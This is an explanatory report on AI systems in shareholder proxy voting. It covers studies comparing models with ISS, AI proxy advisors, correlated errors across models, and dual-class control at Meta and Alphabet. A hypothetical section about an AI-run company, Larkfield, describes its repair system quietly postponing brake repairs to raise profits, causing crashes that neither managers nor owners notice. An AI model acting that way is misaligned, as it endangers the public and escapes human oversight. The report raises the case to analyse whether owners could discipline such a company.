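Lee and Souther (2026), in *Beyond Bias*, tested how often Llama 3.3, a language model that Meta released in December 2024, agreed with ISS's recommendations on 5,185 shareholder proposals from 2009 to 2021. The model received each proposal, the sponsor's supporting statement and the board's reply, and had to answer "For" or "Against" without giving reasons. It matched ISS's recommendation in 71.7% of cases, and in 75% when the researchers also gave it the relevant ISS guideline.

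These figures are less impressive than they sound, because ISS supported 74.1% of the proposals. A program that always answered "For" would have matched ISS more often than Llama did without the guidelines. Llama was especially poor at identifying the proposals that ISS opposed, opposing only 280 of about 1,340, or about one in five. Its answers were still somewhat informative, since ISS opposed 41% of the proposals that Llama opposed, compared with 26% of all proposals.

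Adding the guidelines appeared to improve Llama's results because the sample changed. The 75% figure excludes 619 proposals for which ISS had no published guideline, and Llama had matched ISS on only 42.8% of those. On the remaining 4,566, the paper's figures imply that Llama matched ISS 75.6% of the time without the guidelines, slightly more often than with them. Always answering "For" would probably have matched ISS even more often on these proposals, because ISS generally opposed the ones that were excluded.

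The guidelines did help Qwen3, a newer and larger model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It matched ISS in 31.7% of cases without the guidelines and in 66.3% with them. The change in sample is far too small to explain that difference.

Small changes to the instructions also affected the results. Llama's agreement with ISS fell from 75% to 72.2% when the researchers told it to act as a fund manager instead of an analyst at a proxy advisor, and rose to 76.4% when they told it to follow the guideline strictly. A manager could therefore change some of its votes by rewording a prompt or switching models, even if its written policy stayed the same.

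ISS is also an imperfect standard. In some early years it opposed proposals that it should always have supported under its own guidelines, so not every mismatch was Llama's mistake. The share of ISS guidelines requiring a case-by-case decision also rose from about 15% in 2010 to nearly 45% in 2021. Llama agreed with ISS least often on proposals covered by those guidelines, where two careful analysts might also disagree.

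Lee and Souther's evidence on shareholder support is stronger. Among proposals that ISS supported, those that Llama also supported won 40.2% support on average, compared with 33.9% for those it opposed. The pattern held after controlling for the type of proposal, the sponsor and the company's characteristics, and it also held among mutual funds that often depart from ISS's advice. Llama's choices therefore reflected something that shareholders cared about and ISS's recommendations did not capture, though shareholder support doesn't establish that a proposal is good.

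### Disagreements at companies with consultants

An AI system can also help check a proxy advisor. Lee and Souther looked at companies that disclosed hiring a governance consultant, since a consultant might help management persuade ISS to oppose a shareholder proposal. Llama and ISS agreed on 70.2% of the 507 proposals at these companies, compared with 74.7% elsewhere. ISS opposed a proposal that Llama supported, the outcome management would want, in 19.9% of cases with a consultant and 12.3% without one.

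This result is consistent with companies influencing ISS, but it also has innocent explanations. Companies that hire consultants also write longer replies to proposals and may give ISS more information. Some may already have adopted part of what the proposal requested, which ISS could learn from documents that Llama never received. Most companies don't name their consultant, so the researchers can't tell whether ISS's own consulting business was involved. In a post for ECGI, they say they don't claim that consultants buy favourable recommendations, and they present AI as a benchmark for proxy advisors rather than a replacement.

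The difference between the two groups is useful evidence even though Llama was a poor substitute for ISS overall. If Llama made mistakes equally often at both kinds of company, those mistakes could not explain why disagreement was higher at one. ISS or a regulator could use such a comparison to choose which recommendations to investigate.

### Whether the model already knew the answers

Llama's training text may have included news about votes from 2009 to 2021, so some of its answers could reflect hindsight. The researchers instructed it to use only information from before the date of each company's proxy statement, but a model can't reliably ignore its training. As a better check, they removed the names of companies and other organisations from the text they gave Llama, and its agreement with ISS stayed at a similar level. ISS also keeps most of its recommendations behind a paywall, so many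 of them were probably not in the training text.

Hindsight is a greater concern for another of the paper's results. When Llama supported an environmental or social proposal that shareholders then rejected, the company tended to have more serious environmental or social incidents in the following year. ISS's recommendations did not predict such incidents, and neither Llama nor ISS predicted governance incidents. If Llama could recognise the company, it might have drawn on later news coverage, which is far easier to find than ISS's advice.

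The study can't show how well current AI systems vote. Much more capable models have appeared since Llama 3.3, and JPMorgan's system draws on more than the text of a proposal. The researchers also chose shareholder proposals, which suit their method best because they usually come with a written argument from each side. Most ballot items are director elections, where the documents seldom include a case against the nominee.

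### Predicting which result raises the share price

In *The AI Proxy Advisor*, Bakker, Couvert and colleagues (2026) judged votes by their effect on company value. Their system combines three machine-learning methods to find patterns in data, including the proposal's topic, its sponsor and the company's profits, debt and governance rating. It doesn't read the arguments for a proposal. The researchers used a language model, GPT-5.2, only to sort the proposals by topic.

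The system learns from past votes how share prices moved over three days when proposals passed and when they failed, after allowing for general market movements. It then predicts the price movement under each outcome for every new proposal. For example, it recommends a vote in favour when it predicts that the share price will rise 0.4% if the proposal passes and fall 0.3% if the proposal fails.

Most votes barely move the share price because investors already expect the result. The researchers therefore studied close votes, where the result is more of a surprise. Close votes also allow a fair comparison between otherwise similar companies, as in Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe's earlier study. The researchers tested the system on votes from 2020 to 2024 and trained it only on earlier votes.

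Share prices did better when the result of the vote matched the system's recommendation:

| Votes included | Number of votes | Extra return when the result matched |
|---|---|---|
| Within 2.5 points of the threshold | 181 | 1.51 points |
| Within 3.8 points | 296 | 1.17 points |
| Within 5 points | 388 | 0.97 points |
| Within 7.5 points | 615 | 0.93 points |
| Within 10 points | 816 | 0.76 points |
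| Within 20 points | 2,053 | 0.47 points |

The average of the six figures is 0.97 percentage points, or $97 million for a company worth $10 billion. Each row includes the votes in the rows above it, so the consistency of the figures is weaker evidence than it would be if the samples were separate. The largest gain also comes from the smallest sample. In the widest sample, the gain is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, even though the researchers used a one-sided test, which checks only for a gain and is easier to pass than a two-sided test.

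Most of the difference came from prices falling after votes that went against the system's advice. Among votes within ten points of the threshold, prices fell by 0.56% after those that went against the advice and rose by 0.19% after those that matched it.

The system opposed 78% of the close proposals, so opposing all of them would usually have given the same advice. The average gain therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from judging each company and how much from general scepticism. The system supported only 12% of shareholders' own proposals, which is surprising because Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe found that, in an earlier period, share prices rose when governance proposals narrowly passed.

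Following ISS or Glass Lewis brought no significant gain in returns, and adding their recommendations to the AI system's data didn't improve the system. But the researchers had to infer those recommendations from institutions' voting records, because ISS no longer sells them to academics and Glass Lewis never has. Any errors in these inferences would tend to make the advisors look less useful than they are.

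### What a three-day return leaves out

A three-day return reflects what investors expect from a vote, and they may be wrong, so Bakker and colleagues also looked at the companies a year later. Profit margins, sales and output per worker grew faster at companies where the vote had matched the system's advice. Tobin's Q, a common measure of how highly the market values a company's assets, did not improve significantly, so the evidence for a lasting rise in value is weaker.

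Other news at a shareholder meeting can also move the share price. The result held when the researchers excluded meetings at which some close votes matched the advice and others didn't. However, this check could not rule out the effect of announcements unrelated to the votes.

An investor using the system also has to know in advance which votes will be close. The researchers trained another version to predict results, and it was right for 81% of the votes that turned out to be close. When they used its predictions to choose the votes, the gains remained positive at every margin and were statistically significant at most of them.

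A system that maximises each company's share price separately would also favour pollution like that from the factory described earlier, even when it advises an index fund that owns the companies the pollution harms. The fund would need a system that estimates the effect on its whole portfolio, which is much harder to measure over three days.

If this kind of analysis works, it could remove one reason index fund managers do so little research. A manager that can justify spending only $50,000 on a company might still afford a thorough AI study of it. But managers would still have reasons to avoid conflict with executives. The system supported only 23% of management's proposals in close votes, while shareholders passed 87% of them. A manager that wants to keep a company's retirement plan business might not want to follow such advice.

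### AI representatives for savers

Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, suggest giving each fund investor a language model that votes as she would. Today's voting programmes offer too few options to match the views of an investor who, for example, generally supports climate proposals but makes an exception for the industry she works in. An AI representative could learn her views from an interview or a questionnaire and apply them to every ballot.

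For each proposal, the representative would estimate the probability that its investor supports it. The fund would then weight each estimate by the investor's share of the fund's money and add up the results:

*support* = *v*₁*p*₁ + *v*₂*p*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*p*ₙ

Here *v* is an investor's share of the fund and *p* is the probability that she supports the proposal. Suppose a fund has three investors:

| Investor | Savings | Share of fund (*v*) | Probability of support (*p*) | *v* × *p* |
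|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $600 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Ben | $300 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Carla | $100 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Total | $1,000 | 1.0 | | 0.59 |

Estimated support is 59%. If the fund owns 1,000 shares, it could cast 590 votes for the proposal and 410 against, or follow the majority and cast all 1,000 in favour.

The proposal also allows the fund to turn each probability into a definite vote before adding up the results. Ana's 0.4 then becomes a vote against, while Ben's and Carla's probabilities become votes in favour. Support falls to 40%, and a fund that follows the majority would cast all its votes against. The same estimates can therefore lead to opposite votes, depending on a technical choice that few savers would notice.

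The researchers have not tested the system on shareholders. They suggest asking investors to vote on existing proposals and checking whether the representatives predict their answers. They cite studies in which language models predicted people's views fairly well, especially after long interviews, but warn that accuracy may differ between groups. If the predictions were worse for older savers, for example, those savers would have less influence than the formula suggests.

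Fulay and colleagues also hope that representatives could eventually predict how an investor would vote if she had the time and knowledge to study a proposal properly. That would be more useful than copying a hasty opinion, but much harder to check, because there is no actual vote to compare the prediction with. Researchers could test the predictions by giving some savers the time and expert help to study a proposal, then comparing their decisions with what the representatives predicted. An investor assembly would be a natural setting for this.

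Investors would be able to see how their AI representative voted and why, and correct it when it misunderstood them. This could give influence to people who now ignore their votes. But few eligible investors have chosen a policy from Vanguard's menu, and training a representative would take more effort. The researchers acknowledge that investors might leave everything to the AI and lose interest, and that the law is unclear about who is responsible when a representative gets its investor's wishes wrong.

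Even AI representatives that accurately reflect investors' views could leave investors worse off as a group. In Malenko and Malenko's model, votes based on personal values can impose losses on other investors, and AI representatives would extend that problem to everyone in the fund unless they also took the manager's information into account. Like an investor assembly, they would be most useful on questions about values and much less useful in a contested board election.

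## What happens when many investors rely on similar models

Studies of AI voting have mostly tested one system at a time. A shareholder vote adds up the decisions of many investors, so the result also depends on whether their systems make the same mistakes.

Homogenization here means that different voters share the same errors, which agreement alone doesn't prove. Five funds might all reelect a director because each studied her record and found that she had done well, and their agreement would then be reassuring. It would be homogenization if all five reelected her because they relied on the same model and it missed three of her seven board seats.

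### Why shared errors matter in a vote

Suppose five investors with equal stakes vote on a merger, and each has a 75% chance of judging correctly whether it is good for shareholders. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three of them are right is

10(0.75)³(0.25)² + 5(0.75)⁴(0.25) + (0.75)⁵ ≈ 0.90

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five investors are right. If all five follow one model that is right 75% of the time, they are right or wrong together, so the majority is right only 75% of the time. The group makes the wrong choice more than twice as often as before, even though each investor is just as accurate.

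| How the five investors decide | Each investor is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 75% | 90% |
| One shared model on half the ballots, independently on the rest | 75% | 82% |
| One shared model | 75% | 75% |
| One shared model that is more accurate | 80% | 80% |

An investor who cares only about getting her own vote right should switch to the more accurate model. But if all five switch, the majority's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. Sharing a model improves the result only if the model is right more than 90% of the time, or if the investors are poor judges on their own. Five independent investors who are each right 40% of the time reach the right majority only 32% of the time, so they would do much better sharing a model that is right 80% of the time.

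### What research on monoculture shows

In computer science, "algorithmic monoculture" means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is that a rare shock will make the algorithm fail for all of them at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that monoculture can also do harm without such a shock.

In a model by Kleinberg and Raghavan, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a vendor's more accurate ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the vendor's ranking, the firm that chooses second gets the vendor's second choice. If that firm uses its own ranking instead, it usually gets its own first choice. Under the model's assumptions, that candidate is better on average than the second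 choice on an equally accurate shared ranking. They prove that each firm can be better off using the vendor whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

The result doesn't apply directly to shareholder votes, because the firms compete for candidates while shareholders choose one outcome together. But investors may face a similar problem, since each can have a good reason to adopt a tool that makes the group's decisions worse.

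The loss may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest loss that monoculture could cause in a related hiring market and concludes that it does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. The paper does not determine how large the loss could be in other models of monoculture.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Investors could use different models to avoid shared errors, but the models may still make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

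Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models made fewer errors, but those errors were more alike, even when the models came from different companies.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure, with models that got a legal question wrong choosing the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. This comparison is slightly harsh on the majority vote, because the vote included weaker models and a user may not know in advance which model is best. But for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, so the majority often outvoted a correct answer.

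For numerical forecasts, a standard formula estimates how many independent forecasters a group is worth:

*effective number* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *N* is the number of forecasters and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between different models. By the formula, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, slightly fewer than the 1.3 the paper reports.

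*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together, the copies were right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy, which was right 70.2% of the time.

Changing vendors may not do much to reduce shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates and could not show that models from the same family made more similar errors than unrelated ones. An audit found that mistakes in the answer key, which can make models look wrong together, were not the main cause of the shared errors.

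Agreement between models can easily be mistaken for shared error. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that used randomly chosen models to screen applicants for the same job, with each firm interviewing its top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had picked interviewees at random. But some of those applicants may have been unqualified, in which case rejecting them was not a mistake.

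### What is known about real ballots

No published study appears to have measured how often models make the same errors in votes that investors actually cast. The multiple-choice results can't fill this gap, because most ballot items offer only "for" and "against", so two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. The relevant measure is therefore how often both are wrong. Two models that are each right 75% of the time will both be wrong on about 6% of ballot items if their errors are independent, and on 25% if they always err on the same items.

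The closest evidence comes from Lee and Souther, who gave two models the same 5,185 shareholder proposals. Their figures imply that without a voting policy, Llama supported 87% of the proposals and Qwen3 only 8%. With ISS's guidelines added, Qwen3's support rose to 66%, while Llama's was between 77% and 85% in three versions of the test.

Different models can therefore disagree sharply about how to vote, but giving them the same policy can make their votes much more similar. Funds that use different models might still vote alike if they give the models similar guidelines. These figures can't measure how many errors the models shared, because nobody knows the right answer to most of the proposals.

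### Kekst CNC's test of four models

The communications consultancy Kekst CNC tested how ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity would vote in 49 proxy contests from 2023 to 2025 (Estin, Capuano and Fallati, *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, 2026). Each model got the same prompt on three different days and had to support the company, the activist or a split between them.

| | Company | Split | Activist |
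|---|---|---|---|
| Four models combined | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| Gemini | 23% | 42% | 35% |
| Perplexity | 41% | 7% | 52% |
| ISS, three-year average | 56% | 8% | 36% |
| Glass Lewis, three-year average | 55% | 3% | 42% |
| Actual results of the 49 contests | 59% | 27% | 14% |

Kekst CNC's main conclusion is that AI is more likely than the proxy advisors to support activists, but its test doesn't show this for both advisors. The models supported the activist 45% of the time. The report's own chart shows that, on the same contests, one advisor did so 39% of the time and the other 64%. The advisors' averages in the table, which seem to support the conclusion, cover a different set of contests.

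The combined figure for company support is also hard to reproduce. Kekst CNC (2026) describes 37% as the average across the models, but the models' individual figures of 41%, 37%, 31% and 23% average 33%. The firm may have combined the answers differently. Either figure is well below the 59% of contests that companies won outright.

The test had other weaknesses. In 38% of the contests, at least one model changed its vote when asked again. Kekst CNC told the models to use only information from before each vote, but some responses mentioned that the actual result had proved them right. The models also had no voting policy to follow, so Ervine (2026), in *Proxy Voting*, a blog post for company lawyers, thinks the results may best reflect what an individual investor would get from a chatbot.

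The models relied heavily on proxy advisors, the firms they might replace, citing their support in 71% of recommendations for companies and 58% of those for activists. An investor who drops ISS and asks a chatbot could therefore still unknowingly base votes on ISS's mistakes.

Kekst CNC advises companies on activist campaigns and other disputes, so it benefits if clients believe AI requires a new communications strategy. This is a reason to be careful with the headline, though it doesn't make the data wrong.

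### Writing for machine readers

In a proxy contest, each side traditionally prepares a "fight deck", a long slide presentation for proxy advisors and large investors. The models in Kekst CNC's test almost never cited these decks directly. Press releases, including automated reprints on financial websites, made up nearly a third of the models' sources, compared with 10% for SEC filings and 6% for leading business media.

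Estin and colleagues therefore advise both sides to put their main arguments in press releases and to publicise any support from ISS or Glass Lewis. They also suggest testing whether clients should "flood the zone" with more releases. Ervine passed this idea on to company lawyers in a second *Proxy Voting* post (2026).

Citation counts don't show that press releases change votes. A model might take a fact from a company's release and still support the activist. To test for an effect, Kekst CNC would have had to ask the same question with and without a release.

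Lee and Souther found that Llama was more likely to support a shareholder proposal when the proposal and its supporting statement were longer. This might tempt activists to write longer proposals, but ISS's recommendations showed the same pattern, so the longer ones may simply be better.

The law firm Paul Weiss expects companies and activists to put more effort into persuading investors to use particular data and measures in their systems. For example, whether a fund's system is set to assess a chief executive on one-year or five-year returns could matter more to the vote than anything either side writes.

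Companies also have a legitimate reason to consider how AI systems interpret their disclosures. Sadowsky (2026), in *When AI decides how shareholders vote, boards need to rethink governance*, imagines a system that confuses a board's chair with a former executive of the same name who was involved in a scandal elsewhere. The board also has good reasons for delaying the replacement of its chief executive, but its explanation is scattered across several documents, and the system treats the delay as a weakness. Sadowsky advises boards not to tailor their disclosures to algorithms but to explain such decisions clearly, which would also help human readers.

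Companies have more reason to tailor their wording to a model when many investors share it, because swaying the model could win the votes of every fund that uses it, not just the one fund an analyst works for. A company can also run drafts through a public model until it gets the answer it wants, which it can't do with an analyst at the proxy advisor ISS.

### How a model's own leanings can shift a vote

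A model can also push many votes in the same direction without help from companies. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways a model could vote for someone. A "delegate" predicts how the person would vote, while a "trustee" estimates which vote would serve their interests.

In one version of the trustee, the model gives each option a score from 0 to 100 for its short-term effect on the person and another for its long-term effect. It then combines them:

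*score* = *α* × *short-term effect* + (1 − *α*) × *long-term effect*

Suppose a saver's fund must vote on a proposal to cut a company's emissions. The model scores a vote for it at 30 in the short term and 80 in the long term, and a vote against it at 70 and 50. If *α*, the weight on the short term, is 0.8, voting against scores higher, by 66 to 40. If *α* is 0.2, voting for it scores higher, by 70 to 54. Because the model estimates the effects itself, its biases can influence the result even when the instructions sound neutral.

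The researchers tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 100 invented American voters. On political questions without expert consensus, GPT-4o's predictions of their votes matched its own default position 63% of the time. When GPT-4o emphasised the voters' long-term interests, the figure rose to 83%. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The models' default positions on these questions tended to be liberal.

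The trustee approach also improved some votes by moving them closer to expert opinion, on subjects such as vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food. An instruction to consider long-term interests may therefore improve a vote when the facts are well established but add bias when the disagreement is mostly about values.

Fund managers often say they vote in their clients' long-term interest, and Britain's stewardship code uses similar language. If several managers instruct the same model to vote in that interest without explaining how to weigh profits against emissions, the model may weigh them the same way for every manager.

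The experiment used political questions and older models, so it doesn't show how current systems would vote on corporate ballots. Those systems may not even vote alike, since Llama and Qwen3 had nearly opposite defaults on shareholder proposals.

### Why AI might make votes more diverse

AI could make it cheap to write and apply a separate voting policy for each fund, which used to be expensive. Paul Weiss expects funds run by the same manager to vote differently from one another more often, leaving fewer predictable "house votes". The founder of Pennant AI makes a similar argument ("Default settings produce default answers") in a reply to Kekst CNC that Ervine quotes. Pennant AI has a commercial interest in such systems.

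Qwen3's votes changed greatly when it was given ISS's guidelines, which supports this argument by showing that a written policy can override a model's default. The AI representatives that Fulay and colleagues proposed for individual savers would go further, since each would reflect one investor's views.

Bakker and colleagues argue that their system is less "one-size-fits-all" than the proxy advisors because its advice depends more on each company's circumstances and less on the type of proposal. But the advice doesn't vary between investors, so if every fund used the system, they would all get the same advice on a given ballot.

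Investors with different voting policies can still make the same factual error. Suppose three funds oppose directors with more than four, five and six board seats respectively, and a nominee has seven. All three should vote against her. If they use the same model and it finds only four of her seats, all three will vote for her. AI could therefore make votes on questions of value more diverse, but also lead more investors to make the same factual errors.

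### Whether this is worse than relying on two advisors

Shareholder voting is already close to a monoculture. ECGI's *Can AI Be an Unbiased Proxy Advisor* estimates that roughly 25% of mutual funds vote entirely according to ISS's recommendations.

Whether AI makes shared errors more or less common therefore depends on what it replaces. In the earlier example, if five funds all followed one advisor, the majority would be right 75% of the time. That would rise to 82% if they switched to equally accurate models that gave the same answer on only half the ballots. But if five funds that had done their own research all adopted one model, the share of votes on which the majority was right would fall from 90% to 75%.

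There may be few truly separate systems. Estin and colleagues expect most small and midsize institutions that want AI help to use ordinary chatbots, because they can't afford a system like JPMorgan's. They think even systems that large managers build will probably run on a few major models.

Errors may also become harder to correct. When ISS or Glass Lewis makes a mistake, the company can often see the recommendation and dispute it before the meeting. Sadowsky warns that if a fund's internal system makes a mistake, the company may have no analyst to call and may learn of the problem only from the vote result.

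Better disclosure would help show how shared models affect voting. American funds publish their votes but don't have to say which model they used. If they named the model and its version, researchers could compare how funds that adopted the same model and funds that adopted different ones voted on the same ballot items, before and after adoption. Updates to a popular model would be especially useful to study because they could affect many funds at once for reasons unrelated to any ballot.

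More similar votes wouldn't prove that funds share errors, since the funds might all have become more accurate. To measure shared errors, researchers would need questions with checkable answers, such as how many boards a director sits on or how many meetings she missed. They could give several models the same filings, along with real funds' policies, and count how often the models are wrong together. If two models each get 10% of the facts wrong, using different models protects investors well when both are wrong on only about 1% of the facts, but hardly protects them when both are wrong on nearly 10%.

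## Whether owners could discipline a company run by AI

No study appears to have followed shareholder votes at a company run mostly by AI, so examining whether such votes would work requires an invented example. Larkfield is a parcel company worth $20 billion that earns $1.5 billion a year. AI systems set its prices, plan its routes, schedule repairs to its vans and draft its annual report. People hold all the legal offices. Ten directors and a chief executive approve the strategy and sign the documents, but they can examine only a tiny fraction of the AI systems' decisions. Larkfield's large investors also use AI, which reads the company's documents and recommends how to vote.

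Larkfield's repair system starts postponing brake repairs. Each delay looks harmless, but together they add $100 million a year to profits and cause more crashes, a risk nobody at the company chose to take.

For shareholders to correct this by voting, five things must happen:

1. They learn of the problem.
2. They want to act.
3. They hold enough votes.
4. They agree on a remedy.
5. The company carries it out.

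The argument against relying on owners is that a vote corrects nothing if any of these steps fails, and that AI makes some of them harder. If each step had an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, shareholders would fix the problem only about a third of the time. The 80% figure is illustrative, and everything about Larkfield is conjecture. The votes and share structures of real companies provide some evidence on the second and third steps, but very little on the others.

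### Whether owners would find out

Larkfield's annual report accurately states that repair costs fell by 8% after the company improved its scheduling. An investor's AI system compares Larkfield with its rivals and treats the saving as a sign of good management. The system has read the report correctly, but the report omits the important fact, so reading it faster or more carefully doesn't help. If Larkfield and its investors use similar models, those models may also make the same mistakes about which risks deserve attention.

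Companies run by people also leave things out of their reports, but they have more people in a position to notice than Larkfield does. A depot manager asked to postpone brake repairs to save money, for example, would know what she was doing and might refuse or call a journalist.

On the other hand, AI could make monitoring cheap enough for small owners. Suppose a pension fund owns $1 million of Larkfield stock, and the price will fall by 2% when the crashes become public unless the company fixes the brakes first. An early fix would save the fund $20,000. Two weeks of research by an employee costs about $12,000, so it is worthwhile only if it has at least a 60% chance of leading to a fix. If an AI system could do the same work for $500, a 2.5% chance would be enough.

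The pension fund wouldn't have to rely on Larkfield's own documents, because its system could compare public crash records with the company's repair spending. The fund could then publish its findings, so only one owner out of thousands would have to discover the problem. This is a good reason to think AI could improve the first step, though the $500 figure is a guess. The method works best when a problem leaves evidence outside the company, as crashes do. If Larkfield's pricing system quietly charged more to customers who rarely complain, outsiders might find nothing to compare.

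### Whether owners would want to act

Larkfield's profits are rising, so shareholders who learn about the brakes may not object. Index fund managers also have little to gain from a confrontation.

The closest evidence comes from shareholder proposals about AI. Investors filed 24 of these at Russell 3000 companies in the first half of 2026, up from 18 in 2025, according to Marchis-Mouren and Lapore. Investors withdrew five, and companies left four off the ballot. The other fifteen reached a vote, and none passed. Proposals about practical effects, such as energy use and data practices, averaged 10% to 22% support. Proposals for new oversight structures or broad principles of responsible AI generally got 0% to 4%, if they reached a vote. Larkfield's owners would probably need something like the second kind of proposal.

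Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), a report from a group that campaigns on shareholder voting, found that none of the 25 largest US asset managers or the 25 largest US public pension funds explicitly mentioned AI in their voting policies. San Francisco's pension fund, which is smaller, has a policy of generally ignoring AI oversight when it votes, unless poor oversight has materially harmed shareholders. Under that policy, the fund would have no reason to oppose Larkfield's directors until the crashes had cost the company money. Railpen, which manages British railway pensions, could act sooner, because its policy allows a vote against the responsible director when AI has an "egregious social impact" and governance is inadequate.

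The 2026 protest vote at Amazon tested whether investors would punish directors for keeping an AI proposal off the ballot. A union-backed investor group opposed four directors over seven excluded proposals, one of which was about responsible AI. ISS endorsed all four directors, according to Westcott, and each won at least 90% of the vote. The median governance committee chair in the Russell 3000 won 94.1%, so the protest probably reduced their support by a few percentage points at most. No one can tell how much of the opposition concerned AI, because the group was also protesting the exclusion of proposals on immigration and unions.

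Low support may reflect poor proposals more than indifference to AI. For example, a Canadian church pension plan asked Alphabet to write AI oversight into the charter of its audit committee. Alphabet replied that its board already had technical expertise and had created a separate risk and compliance committee in October 2025. An investor who wanted close oversight of AI could reasonably have voted no because of that reply, or yes because the new committee met once in 2025. Proposals on practical effects received more support, which fits this explanation because they are easier to connect to a company's costs. A fairer test would be a well-drafted proposal at a company where AI had already caused an expensive failure.

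### Why earlier support looks higher

Other researchers have published much higher figures. Sustainalytics' *Investor Views on AI Oversight* reports average "adjusted" support of 30% for 15 AI proposals at US companies, almost double the 16% for other environmental and social proposals. Majority Action counts 18 AI proposals that reached a vote in 2025. Eight won more than 20% "independent" support, and five of those won more than 30%.

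These figures don't establish that investors lost interest in 2026, partly because the samples differ. Marchis-Mouren and Lapore count 18 AI proposals filed in 2025, while Majority Action counts 18 voted on, so the two must define the category differently unless every proposal reached a vote. Marchis-Mouren and Lapore's 6% average for "AI accountability" covers only eight of the proposals in 2026.

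Adjusted figures for shareholder support generally leave out the votes of founders and other insiders, and doing so can triple the percentage. At Meta's 2026 meeting, a proposal for a report on how the company oversees the data used in its AI received 504 million votes for and 4,447 million against, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). That is 10.2% support. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, controls 3,419 million votes. If he cast them all against the proposal, support among other shareholders was 32.9%, with 504 million votes for and 1,028 million against.

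The table gives both measures for the AI proposals at Meta and Alphabet, and for proposals to give every share an equal vote. The adjusted figures come from *Meta AGM Results*, a newsletter post, and *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells data from SEC filings.

| Proposal in 2026 | Official support | Estimated support without insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: oversight of data used in AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
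| Meta: oversight of data used in AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Alphabet: AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Meta: data protection in AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Alphabet: AI oversight by the audit committee | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet: water use and AI | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Alphabet: equal votes for every share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Meta: equal votes for every share | 26.5% | 85.2% |

The six AI proposals averaged about 7% support in the official count and 23% after adjustment. The adjusted average is still below the 30% that Sustainalytics found, but six votes at two companies are too few to show a decline. The best comparison over time is Alphabet's proposal on AI data, which won 12.3% in 2025 and 12.2% in 2026.

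*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* gives the highest possible figure for outside support, although it calls its method conservative. It assumes that insiders voted all their special shares against every shareholder proposal. If insiders voted some of those shares for a proposal or left some unvoted, outside support must have been lower than the estimate. The error is probably small at Meta, where holders of nearly all the special shares took part.

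Nobody outside these companies can check the estimates, because neither company publishes its results by share class. Shareholders have asked Meta to do so, arguing that separate counts would show whether the two groups agree, according to PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. That proposal won 20.1% of the vote in 2026, or an estimated 64.7% without Zuckerberg's votes. A bill introduced in Congress in July would require such counts.

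### Who holds the votes at Meta and Alphabet

The special shares at Meta and Alphabet are examples of dual-class stock, in which one class of shares carries more votes than another. Founders usually keep the class with more votes and sell the other to the public. Meta's Class B shares carry ten votes each and its Class A shares carry one.

The share counts in Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) are enough to calculate Zuckerberg's voting power. On April 1, 2026, he controlled 341,823,978 Class B shares and 639,347 Class A shares, which gave him

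10 × 341,823,978 + 639,347 = 3,418,879,127 votes

All shareholders together had

10 × 342,377,716 + 2,196,045,588 = 5,619,822,748 votes

Zuckerberg had 60.8% of the votes with 13.5% of the shares. BlackRock, the largest outside holder listed, had 7.2% of the Class A shares and 2.8% of the votes.

He could give up many of his shares without losing control. Suppose a founder owns a fraction *s* of a company's shares, each with ten votes, and everyone else's shares carry one. The founder has a majority when

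10*s* > 1 − *s*

which is true whenever *s* is more than one eleventh, or about 9.1%. Zuckerberg could sell nearly a third of his shares and still outvote everyone else combined, provided the shares he sold became ordinary Class A shares, as usually happens.

At Alphabet, founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold 27.4% and 25.3% of the votes. Together they can win any ordinary vote, but outside shareholders could decide the result if the founders disagreed. Alphabet pays its employees in Class C shares, which have no vote, so it can keep issuing stock without weakening the founders' control.

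Even the most popular AI proposal won only an estimated 37.6% of the outside vote, so the AI proposals would have failed without founder control. Founder control did defeat the proposals for equal voting rights, which outside shareholders overwhelmingly supported. It may also protect individual directors. *Meta AGM Results* estimates that John Elkann, a Meta director, won only 44.6% of the votes excluding Zuckerberg's, but he was comfortably reelected.

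Shareholders can't easily remove dual-class share structures. Westcott reports that NIKE left a proposal on dual-class stock off its ballot because the main holder of the shares with extra votes would not agree to the change. A proposal by New York City's pension funds to end Airbnb's unequal voting rights within seven years won 6.6% of the vote.

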